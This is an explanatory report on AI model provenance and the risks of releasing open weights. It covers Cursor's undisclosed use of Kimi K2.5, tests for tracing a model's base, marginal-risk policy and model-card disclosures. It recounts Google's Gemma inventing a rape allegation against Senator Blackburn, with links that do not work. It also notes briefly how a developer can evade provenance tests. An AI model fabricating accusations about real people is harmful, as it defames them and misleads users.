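Cursor sells a programming environment with a built-in AI agent. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model it described as "frontier-level" for coding. In the launch post, Cursor credited the model's improvement partly to its first round of *continued pretraining*, further training on a large body of text or code. But eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the post did not name the model Cursor had started with.

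According to VentureBeat, a developer named Fynn identified the underlying model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who had examined the model.

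Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model was spent on the base and the rest on Cursor's own training. The Decoder describes the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different quantity. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model.

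Moonshot responded that it was proud to have provided the foundation and that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. The remaining complaint was about attribution. Moonshot had published K2.5 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, which requires commercial products above a certain size to display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first. But a private agreement can replace a licence's public terms, so the companies' statements don't establish whether Cursor broke the licence.

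Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) followed shortly after and was much more open. It names Kimi K2.5 as the base and says Cursor also considered DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model. It describes continued pretraining on data that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of Cursor's software. Fireworks ran the model during reinforcement learning.

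A later version, Composer 2.5, also started from K2.5 and was trained the same way on more tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor did not disclose the data used for the additional training. By then, Cursor was also training new models from scratch, which would have no outside base model to disclose.

### Was Composer 2 a different model?

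Cursor argued in its defence that its own training had made Composer 2 perform very differently from Kimi K2.5. Its technical report supports this for programming. K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%.

The public evidence is weaker on a third test, SWE-bench Multilingual. In Cursor's software, K2.5 scored 65.1% and Composer 2 scored 73.7%, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for K2.5 in its own set-up, and Cursor calls the two models' performance similar. Composer 2, unlike K2.5, had also been trained in Cursor's software, which would favour it in any comparison there. Cursor's customers do benefit from that advantage, because they use the model in the same software.

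The share of computing power is weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure how much of the base model's behaviour remains. According to the technical report, each step of reinforcement learning changed the weights only slightly, although many small changes can add up. The share can still matter legally, because EU guidance uses a compute threshold to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider.

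None of these results measures factual reliability. The closest measure in the report is FreshBench, a set of questions about programming libraries that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. K2.5 answered 83.2% of them correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9%. Cursor used these scores to choose a base model, but it gives no FreshBench score for Composer 2 and doesn't report how often it hallucinates or abstains, so a customer would have to test it to find out. Composer 2 may well recall more about programming than K2.5 did, because it was trained on so much code. It may also guess more often, because reinforcement learning tends to increase guessing when the rewards don't discourage it.

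When Cursor chose the base model for Composer 2, it ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents, because it had found that reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much that the earlier scores predict the final model's performance poorly. A buyer who judged Composer 2 by the published coding scores of its base, K2.5, would have relied on evidence that Cursor had rejected.

### What the name was worth to a buyer

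Without the base model's name, a buyer could not check whether Cursor was meeting the terms of that model's licence. A company whose contracts or security rules exclude models from certain countries could not tell whether it was complying. Buyers also could not tell whether two products shared a base model. If a company writes code with one assistant and reviews it with another, and both are built on K2.5, the second may miss mistakes that the first tends to make.

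With the base model's name, buyers could also have found existing test results, including K2.5's poor score on AA-Omniscience. Composer 2 may be better or worse, but a careful buyer who saw that score would have tested how readily Composer 2 declines to answer rather than guessing.

Customers could not have learned from the base model's name alone what data Cursor added, what behaviour it rewarded, or where their code was processed. The processing location depends on the host, so a customer worried about code reaching China would have needed to know who ran the model as well as who trained it.

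Even the name "Composer 2" may not identify one fixed set of weights. The leaked identifier contains "0317" and "s515", which look like a date and a training step. If so, the identifier specified the model more precisely than anything in the launch post, and an investigator would need that kind of detail to reproduce an error.

### Declared lineage and signed records

The simplest record of a model's origin is a statement by its publisher. Hugging Face has a field for naming the base model, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. The paper cites an earlier survey that found more than 60% of the models there named no parent. A hub also can't record the origin of a model that never appears on it. Cursor, for example, sold access to Composer 2 without publishing its weights.

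A *bill of materials* is a more detailed statement, like a list of ingredients. For a fine-tune, it could name the exact version of the base model, the added data, the software and the licences. The fine-tuner can include a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them, and then sign the whole list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that it hasn't changed since.

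A fine-tuner that wanted to hide its base could still sign a false list or leave the base out. But the signature would be good evidence of who made the false statement, which could matter in a dispute. Customers of a hosted product can't compute the hash of the weights, because they never receive them. They would have to trust the host or rely on secure hardware of the kind that Cai and colleagues recommend for checking hosts.

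### Tests that compare weights

If the weights of both models are available, a test can compare them to check whether one model was derived from the other. Developers normally begin training from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. One common measure treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a Mistral model with a heavily quantized copy of it and got 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

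Their tool combines this measure with three others and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may occupy 15 gigabytes. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With samples this small, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%, and the rate of missed parents about 20%. The tool failed to identify the parent of a model whose makers had added layers, and Bin Adil and Aamir left that model out of the main test.

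The 13 models included two that had gone through continued pretraining on code, as Composer 2 had. The tool gave at least a 98% probability of descent in every such case. However, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that heavy further training can make several existing tests fail. They could still identify the parent of a model trained on web pages after further training on simple stories, but not after further training on code, apparently because they were partly measuring how similar the training texts were. A new test that relies on traces of the random starting weights identified the right parent in both cases.

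Comparing weights cannot detect *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may copy the other's factual mistakes without sharing any of its weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights in ways that leave its answers unchanged but defeat the simpler comparisons.

### Tests that need only the answers

A customer of a closed product has to identify its base model from its replies. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for shared mistakes, because two good models often give the same right answers even when they are unrelated. They search 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 that the suspected base gets wrong confidently and consistently, in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. In one example, a fine-tune of a Qwen model gave the same answer as its base on 39 of the 40 questions,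 while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs when set to flag 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older tests detected between 7% and 19%. Much of that difference arose because the older tests did worse when the two models in a pair received the questions in different formats. When every model received the same plain format, the best older test detected 82% and the new one 90%.

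A 1% rate of false matches is low when checking one suspected base model, but the chance of a false match grows with the number of models tested. Suppose a customer doesn't know which base a product uses and tests it against 50 candidates, one of which is correct. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among the other 49 is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39%. A customer who found more than one match would need other evidence to choose between them.

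The tester also needs the probabilities that the suspected base model assigns to its answers. Anyone with enough hardware can get these from an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model would usually have to run the test itself.

A developer that recorded the order of its training data can also test whether another model was built on its own. Models tend to memorize text better if it appeared later in training, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's memory follows the order of the base's training data. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tunes tested, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters, the result would occur by chance less than about once in 100 million times. This is much stronger evidence than a 1% false-match rate, but only someone who knows the training order can obtain it, which for Kimi K2.5 probably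 means Moonshot.

It is hard to know how well these tests would have worked on Composer 2. It has about a trillion parameters, while the largest model in the multiple-choice study has 14 billion, and few of the fine-tuned models in any of the studies are likely to have had as much further training. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which describes one of the older methods, explicitly assumes that fine-tuning changes a model only a little. Zhang, Safronov and Martin also did not test models whose makers were trying to avoid detection. Since most of their questions come from one public collection, a fine-tuner could train a model to answer them differently.

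A positive result may not settle a dispute either. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against making an accusation based only on their own score, because a false one can do serious harm. They recommend checking the score against licences, documentation and development records.

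## Does releasing the weights of an unreliable model add risk?

Releasing the weights of an unreliable model can raise or lower the total harm from false answers, depending mainly on what its users would otherwise have used. For example, programmers who switch from a more reliable closed model will see more invented software packages, while those who switch from a less reliable open-weight model will see fewer. Researchers use the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They developed the idea to assess deliberate misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks, so it needs some changes to cover unintentional errors.

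### Six steps for assessing a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk. A foundation model is a large, general model that people adapt to many tasks, and the researchers call it open if its weights are widely available. One of their examples is the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The method has six steps:

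1. **Identify the threat**, including who would carry it out and how. In this example, the culprits are usually individuals who target people they know or public figures.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** People had long made such pictures with Photoshop and face-swapping tools. A single automated program on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
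3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People had fine-tuned open models to depict particular victims, which made the pictures much easier for non-experts to produce. There were several documented cases of harm.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.** Many of the models run on a laptop or phone, so keeping them from people is not feasible. Acting against specialised fine-tunes and against the distribution of the pictures is more practical.
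6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones that are already public.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use models too. But assessments of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that, by July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

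The researchers also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six incomplete. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet. The studies weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had made society less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has limits. It can't show whether a release's benefits outweigh its risks, it leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

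### How US policy has used the idea

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, adopted marginal risk as the basis for a government report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). *Dual-use* means that a model could serve both civilian purposes and serious attacks. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

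- The risk is greater for powerful models with public weights than for similar closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

NTIA admitted that current evidence made this hard to assess, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. A government that waits for proof of harm may therefore get it too late to keep the weights private. NTIA still advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. FedScoop reported that the plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary, possibly by limiting access to some models.

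US policy has stayed close to that advice, though pressure to change it has grown. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement for publishing a model. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that open-weight models made by US companies would be exempt from the review. Sources told The Daily Signal that the government might include open models later (*SCOOP*, 2026).

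Between those two events, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised a public letter against restrictions, and dozens of companies signed it. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign.

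Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, reply that closer scrutiny of open-weight models could protect the largest companies from competition. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight ones.

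*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three congressional bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking an open-weight model would work only before its weights are published.

The debate in Washington over releasing weights is mostly about attacks and competition with China, so it offers little guidance on ordinary false answers. A policy aimed at the most powerful models would also miss many of the least reliable ones. Small models still invent about a quarter of the software package names they recommend, but NTIA's analysis excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

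### When nobody intends the harm

Kapoor and colleagues limited their method to intentional misuse. Someone who makes fake sexual pictures wants the model's output and will remove any safeguard that blocks it. But a programmer who asks for a package wants a real one, loses time or worse if the name is false, and has good reason to report the error.

Model errors are easier to guard against than misuse because users want the safeguard to work. For example, an integrator can check that every package the model suggests is in the registry, and no honest programmer will try to disable that check. Safeguards against misuse have to withstand users who are trying to defeat them, which developers of open-weight models have found very difficult.

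A model that knows more biology may be more useful to an attacker, but it will probably give a student fewer wrong answers. A developer could therefore test a small model for dangerous abilities, correctly find none, and still release a model that is wrong about medicines much more often than the models people already use.

Misuse and factual error also call for different tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing a model by the worst behavior a well-resourced attacker could produce by fine-tuning it. This makes sense for misuse, because the attacker can pass the altered model on to others. To estimate harm from error, a developer needs to know how the model responds to ordinary people's everyday questions and how often they act on a wrong answer.

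A model's false answers can also harm people who don't use it. If a doctor relies on a false answer about a drug, the patient suffers, even though the patient didn't choose the model and couldn't check its answer. The doctor wants such errors found but may not notice them.

The six steps still work with these changes. For the coding assistant that recommends a nonexistent package, the threat is slopsquatting, in which an attacker publishes malware under the invented name. Without the release, programmers would still get some invented names from other models, including the leading closed ones. Existing defences include lists of approved packages and cooldowns on new ones. The main assumption is that more integrators will adopt these defences.

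Evidence of added risk is missing. Error rates alone can't provide it, because they don't show what the programmers would have done without the new model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the same gap for open-weight models in general, and says it is unclear how much risk they will add compared with closed ones.

### What would people use instead?

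If the developer kept the weights private, some people would use a better closed model. Half of the developers in SlashData's survey already used both open-weight and closed models, so many could switch easily. Others would find the closed model too expensive for the job. Interconnects predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, where a company may make millions of requests and small differences in price matter.

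Other people would choose a different open-weight model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese ones as the global default, so if an American company withholds a model, its would-be users may turn to Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Whether that raises or lowers the number of false answers depends on which model is more reliable at the task, which can't be inferred from the developer's nationality.

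Interconnects similarly argues that if the United States banned open-weight models above some amount of training computation, another country would eventually train and publish one, and it would reach American users with less oversight. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would keep capable models away from people, but a weaker defence of any particular release, because the foreign model might appear a year later or be more reliable.

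Some people would use no model at all if the weights weren't released. A clinic without a reliable internet connection can't switch to a closed service, and a hobbyist may not want to pay for one. Their use of the new model adds to total use, so it brings both new benefits and new errors.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model that causes *h* harmful errors per use. A harmful error here means a false answer that someone acts on and that hurts somebody. Let *N* be the number of new uses, which would not have happened without the release. Let *S* be the number of uses that people switch from another model, and *g* that model's harmful errors per use. Then:

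added harm = *N* × *h* + *S* × (*h* − *g*)

If people switch from several models, the developer calculates the last part separately for each one and adds the results. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary markets, using invented numbers. The new model causes 2 harmful errors per 1,000 uses in both markets.

| What people would use without the release | Harmful errors per 1,000 uses | Uses that move, market A | Added harm, market A | Uses that move, market B | Added harm, market B |
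|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 400,000 | +800 | 100,000 | +200 |
| A better closed model | 1 | 500,000 | +500 | 200,000 | +200 |
| A worse open-weight model | 4 | 100,000 | −200 | 700,000 | −1,400 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | +1,100 | 1,000,000 | −1,000 |

The release adds 1,100 harmful errors in market A and prevents 1,000 in market B, although the model and the number of uses are the same in both. If there were no new uses, the release would reduce harm whenever more than a third of the uses had switched from the worse open-weight model.

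The line for people who would use no model is the easiest to get wrong. It assumes that they would otherwise make no harmful errors, but they might search the web, ask a friend or guess. If those methods caused 3 harmful errors per 1,000 attempts, the line for market A would change from +800 to −400, and the total from +1,100 to −100. A careful estimate therefore has to include the errors people make without AI, which tests of models do not measure.

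A developer can't get harm rates from a hallucination test. AA-Omniscience uses unusually hard questions, and a false answer does no harm if the user checks it or doesn't act on it. The same weights can also cause harm at different rates in different products.

Counting the benefits can change the decision. Suppose that in market A each new use is worth 50 cents to the user, and each use that moves from the closed model saves 10 cents. The benefits then total $250,000. If the average harmful error costs $100, the 1,100 extra errors cost $110,000 and the release does more good than harm. At $1,000 per error, they cost $1.1 million and the release does much more harm than good. The break-even point is about $227 per error.

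Lower cost is also one of the main arguments companies make for open-weight models. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cited it when urging Congress to preserve access to these models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But when a company saves money by switching to a less reliable model, its customers may be the ones who suffer from the additional errors.

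### A baseline that rises with every release

If developers always compare a new model with those already available, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. If each of 20 releases raised the risk of an attack by 5% over the one before, the final risk would be about 2.7 times the original.

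*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge an open-weight release by comparing it with those already available. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b after finding that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models performed about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The release added little compared with those models, but the next developer could make the same argument and include gpt-oss-120b in the comparison.

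The *International AI Safety Report* proposes setting a fixed level of tolerable risk first, then measuring each added risk against it. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review from time to time whether growing capabilities have changed what they can safely release. NTIA had already warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

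The objection is weaker for honest error, because newer models tend to make fewer errors at a given task. Total harm could still rise. If new models halved the error rate but use tripled, harmful errors would rise by 50%. That is a reason to improve the products people use, but it does not show that any one release made things worse. In market B, if the new model had been withheld, most of its users would have used one that was wrong twice as often.

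The objection does expose a common way to cheat, which is for a developer to pick a public model worse than its own and claim to have improved matters. A developer can nearly always find such a model. The right comparison is with the model that likely users would otherwise have chosen, which may be better than the one the developer picks.

A fixed limit on errors is also hard to apply to a general model. People might reasonably accept one wrong answer in 50 about film trivia but not about drug doses, and the developer does not know which questions people will ask.

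### Weights that nobody can recall

Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry more risk, partly because developers can't withdraw published weights. Mistakenly publishing is therefore worse than mistakenly waiting, because a developer who waits can still publish later.

Another example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 95% chance that its model will prevent 1,000 harmful errors in the first year, as in market B, and a 5% chance that a hidden fault will add 30,000. Publishing now would add 550 errors on average (0.05 × 30,000 − 0.95 × 1,000). If the developer instead ran the model on its own service for three months first, and this reliably revealed any fault with little harm, it would lose a quarter of the first year's benefit but avoid publishing a faulty model. On average, that would prevent about 710 errors (0.95 × 750).

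Some developers already give people access to a model before releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a paid service, and became available for download only after safety tests. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes GLM, helped write their framework, so the example isn't independent evidence that the approach works. Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights.

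A trial on the developer's own service can't show how the model will behave after hosts quantize it or fine-tuners train it further, and a rare fault may not appear in three months. The developer can also learn from the trial only if it looks for false answers as well as dangerous ones.

Developers can't recall released weights, but this matters less for errors than for misuse. Someone who wants to make fake pictures has a reason to keep an old model that lacks safeguards, while a pharmacist who learns that a model confuses two drugs has every reason to stop using it. A warning can therefore achieve much of what a recall would, if it reaches the people who run the model. However, the developer usually doesn't know who they are.

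### Old versions and copied faults

Even an old model without a serious fault becomes a problem when people keep using it after better ones appear. Suppose a free model that causes only 0.5 harmful errors per 1,000 uses arrives a year after the release in market B. If people still use the older model 300,000 times a year, it will cause 450 more harmful errors a year than the new one would. After a little over two years, these extra errors would cancel out the 1,000 that the release prevented in its first year.

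But those 450 errors count against the release only if the same people would otherwise have moved to the new model. People who don't update one open-weight model may not update another. If they would otherwise still be using the older model that causes 4 harmful errors per 1,000 uses, the release still prevents 600 errors a year. The argument about old versions is therefore strongest when the alternative is a closed service, which replaces its models whether or not customers notice.

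Being able to keep an old version also has benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that research has become hard to reproduce because closed developers retire models. An integrator that has tested one version for a year knows many of its faults and may have built checks for them. A new version may make fewer errors overall but make some that those checks don't catch. A company is right to keep an old version if it has compared the two and found the old one better for its purpose, but not if it never compared them.

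Fine-tuning can spread a base model's faults to other products. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few base models, a flaw in one base can cause related failures in all the products built on it. Correcting an open-weight base helps only those who adopt the new version, and fine-tuners may have to repeat their training on it. Some will have lost interest by then, so many products would probably keep the fault.

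Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models may instead make such shared failures less severe, because people customise them in different ways. Both effects are real, since fine-tuning can remove some of a base model's faults, as it did in Spracklen and colleagues' experiments, while leaving others in place.

Closed models can also spread faults widely. If a million people use one closed model, they are all exposed to its faults, and a bad update reaches them all at once. The risk depends on how many people rely on the same model and how quickly a correction reaches them. A closed service can usually deliver corrections faster, while a market with many different open-weight models may expose fewer people to the same fault. That benefit is small if nearly everyone builds on the same two or three base models.

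### What people gain by holding the weights

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them lets more people find and correct a model's faults. Kapoor and colleagues caution that public weights allow this scrutiny but don't guarantee that anyone will do it. Outsiders are well placed to find faults that show up in systematic tests, but a closed developer is better placed to notice rare faults that appear only in everyday use, because it has records of that use.

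Users can partly make up for this by reporting errors, and unlike people who misuse a model, they want to. But if a host runs a fine-tuned model inside another company's product, a user may not know whom to tell.

Independent repair mainly benefits people with the skill to do it. It would lower *h*, the harm rate of the released model, in the calculation above. But the developer should count only repairs that need the weights, such as further training or a change in how the model picks words. An integrator can also add a registry check to a closed model, so that improvement is not a benefit of release.

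The case for release is clearest where people need to use confidential documents. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company can run an open-weight model on its own computers to answer questions from those records. For this use, faithfulness to the document matters more than good recall, and some models with poor recall, such as Kimi K2.5, handle documents well.

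A closed service isn't a real alternative for that hospital, so its better recall is irrelevant. The comparison should be with another local model or with staff who read the records themselves, and busy staff also make mistakes. Other hospitals may be able to use a closed service under a strict contract, and for them the closed model's lower error rate is a reason not to switch.

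## What should a developer test, disclose and support when it releases weights?

In late October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn learned that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) reported that the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" had produced a story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign. Nobody had ever made such an accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998. The response also included links to supposed news articles, which led to error pages or unrelated stories.

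Google responded the next day by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models. In a statement reproduced in TheFly's *Google says Gemma no longer available on AI Studio*, the company said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool". Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could download it.

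Google relied on a statement of intended use and a partial withdrawal, and neither did much to address the false answer. A developer can do more before release, mainly by measuring how often its model makes false statements and publishing the result. The developers of three leading open-weight models of 2026 left that figure out of their main documents, and EU law doesn't clearly require it.

### Was Gemma meant for factual questions?

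Google repeated its defence in writing a week later. Karan Bhatia, a company vice-president, told Blackburn that small open models like Gemma "are not designed to be factual assistants" and are meant for developers to customise (Axios, *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash*, 2025).

But Google had described Gemma differently in its *model card*, the document a developer publishes to explain what a model is for and how well it works. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* identifies the withdrawn model as Gemma 3. In *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, a card for one version of Gemma 3, Google calls the family well suited to question answering. It lists chatbots among the intended uses, along with helping researchers by "answering questions about specific topics". It also warns that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may make incorrect statements.

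The same card gives scores on two tests of factual recall. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 85.5% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 36.1% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google's search engine. The smallest, with 1 billion, scored 39.8% and 9.5%. So Google published some poor results on factual questions and still recommended Gemma for answering questions.

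Google has a stronger argument when it calls Gemma a developer's tool, because AI Studio required users to declare that they were developers. But Gemma could have given the same false answer about Blackburn to a developer, or to the users of any chatbot that the developer built.

Bhatia also blamed users who "enter a misleading premise". The question about Blackburn is whether an accusation exists, and it doesn't assert that one does. A reliable model would reply that it has no information about one.

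A statement of intended use is reasonable guidance for an integrator, who should read it before building a product. It gives little protection to people using a chat window, who can ask anything and see only a confident answer with links underneath. Few of them read a model card first. On its own website, Google could also have filtered out answers that accuse a named person of a crime, or automatically checked that the links worked.

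Blackburn made a similar point in a second letter (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). Google's closed model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that the harm was avoidable. One good answer doesn't prove that, because Gemini is a different model and its service may include search or filters. But it does suggest that Google could have offered a safer system on a website it controlled.

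Blackburn saw the false stories as evidence of bias against conservatives. Bhatia replied that the same thing happens with names from other parties. Blackburn's two examples, herself and the activist Robby Starbuck, can't settle this, but a developer could by asking the model the same questions about several hundred politicians from each party.

A broader version of that test would be useful before any release. A developer could pick 1,000 public figures and ten crimes that none of them has ever been accused of, then ask the model about every combination. If the model makes no false accusations in those 10,000 questions, and errors are independent, the true rate for such questions is probably below 0.03%. If it makes even one, the developer can investigate while it still has the only copy of the weights.

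### What withdrawal achieved

Removing Gemma from AI Studio kept casual users from finding it on Google's own website but had no effect on copies people had already downloaded. Blackburn said more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though this is probably the number of downloads, since one person or company can download a model many times.

Google had no clear contractual right to recall those copies either. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, allow Google to end a user's licence and require them to delete the model, but only if the user has broken the terms, and running a faulty model for a lawful purpose doesn't break them.

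About five months later, Google released Gemma 4 and offered its two largest versions in AI Studio. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*, reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and 100,000 variants. The new model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, again lists chatbots and answering questions about specific topics as intended uses. Gemma 4 may well be more reliable than Gemma 3, but Google doesn't publish the figures that would show it.

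### What the model cards leave out

The table compares what three developers published with major open-weight releases in 2026. The settings listed for Kimi K3 are the ones Moonshot used in its own tests, while the others are the ones the developers recommend to users.

| | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of short factual questions | None | 57.9% on SimpleQA Verified | None |
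| Rate of false answers or abstention | None | None in the technical documentation | None |
| Intended uses | Chatbots, summaries, questions about specific topics | Everyday use, including answering questions | No list |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.95 for agents, 1.0 otherwise | 1.0 for agents, 0.95 for single-step tasks |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Moonshot's own |

Model cards are most useful for their guidance on settings. DeepSeek's advice on top-p, which comes from the card for a later version of V4 Pro that it labels 0813, is the reverse of what Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A host that applied one top-p value to every model would therefore run some of them differently from how their developers intended.

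Google's Gemma 4 card provides less information about recall than the Gemma 3 card because it omits TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The Gemma 3 card accompanies a version quantized to 4 bits, but its scores are for the models before Google trained them to follow instructions and quantized them. Google writes that the 4-bit version preserves similar quality but gives no scores for it.

Moonshot's card for Kimi K3 has results from more than 40 tests. Several come from Artificial Analysis, including the score on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that score together with a rise in hallucination rate from K2.6 to K3 on AA-Omniscience, which the card omits. Moonshot may not have been hiding bad news, because K3's overall score on AA-Omniscience had improved. But an integrator who relied on the card would not have learned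 that K3 guessed more readily than K2.6.

DeepSeek published a factual score that could mislead a buyer into thinking V4 Pro is much more reliable than Kimi K2.6. On the model's Hugging Face page, DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro answered 57.9% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 36.9% for K2.6 and 46.2% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. On AA-Omniscience, however, V4 Pro gave more wrong answers than right ones, while K2.6 gave more right answers than wrong ones. A score that counts only right answers doesn't show whether the model abstained or answered incorrectly on the other 42%.

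Google also publishes cards for its closed models, but keeping the weights private evidently doesn't lead a company to document its errors well. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company promises to describe known limitations and how it has tried to reduce them. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms and policies, quotes the later card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refers readers back to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations. Unless Google updates the older card, it can't include faults that first appeared in the newer model.

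Outside testers partly make up for these omissions. Artificial Analysis measures hallucination rates for the leading open-weight and closed models, so a buyer can compare Kimi K3 with Gemini, but someone choosing among 100,000 variants of Gemma usually can't find rates for them.

### What safety reviews look for

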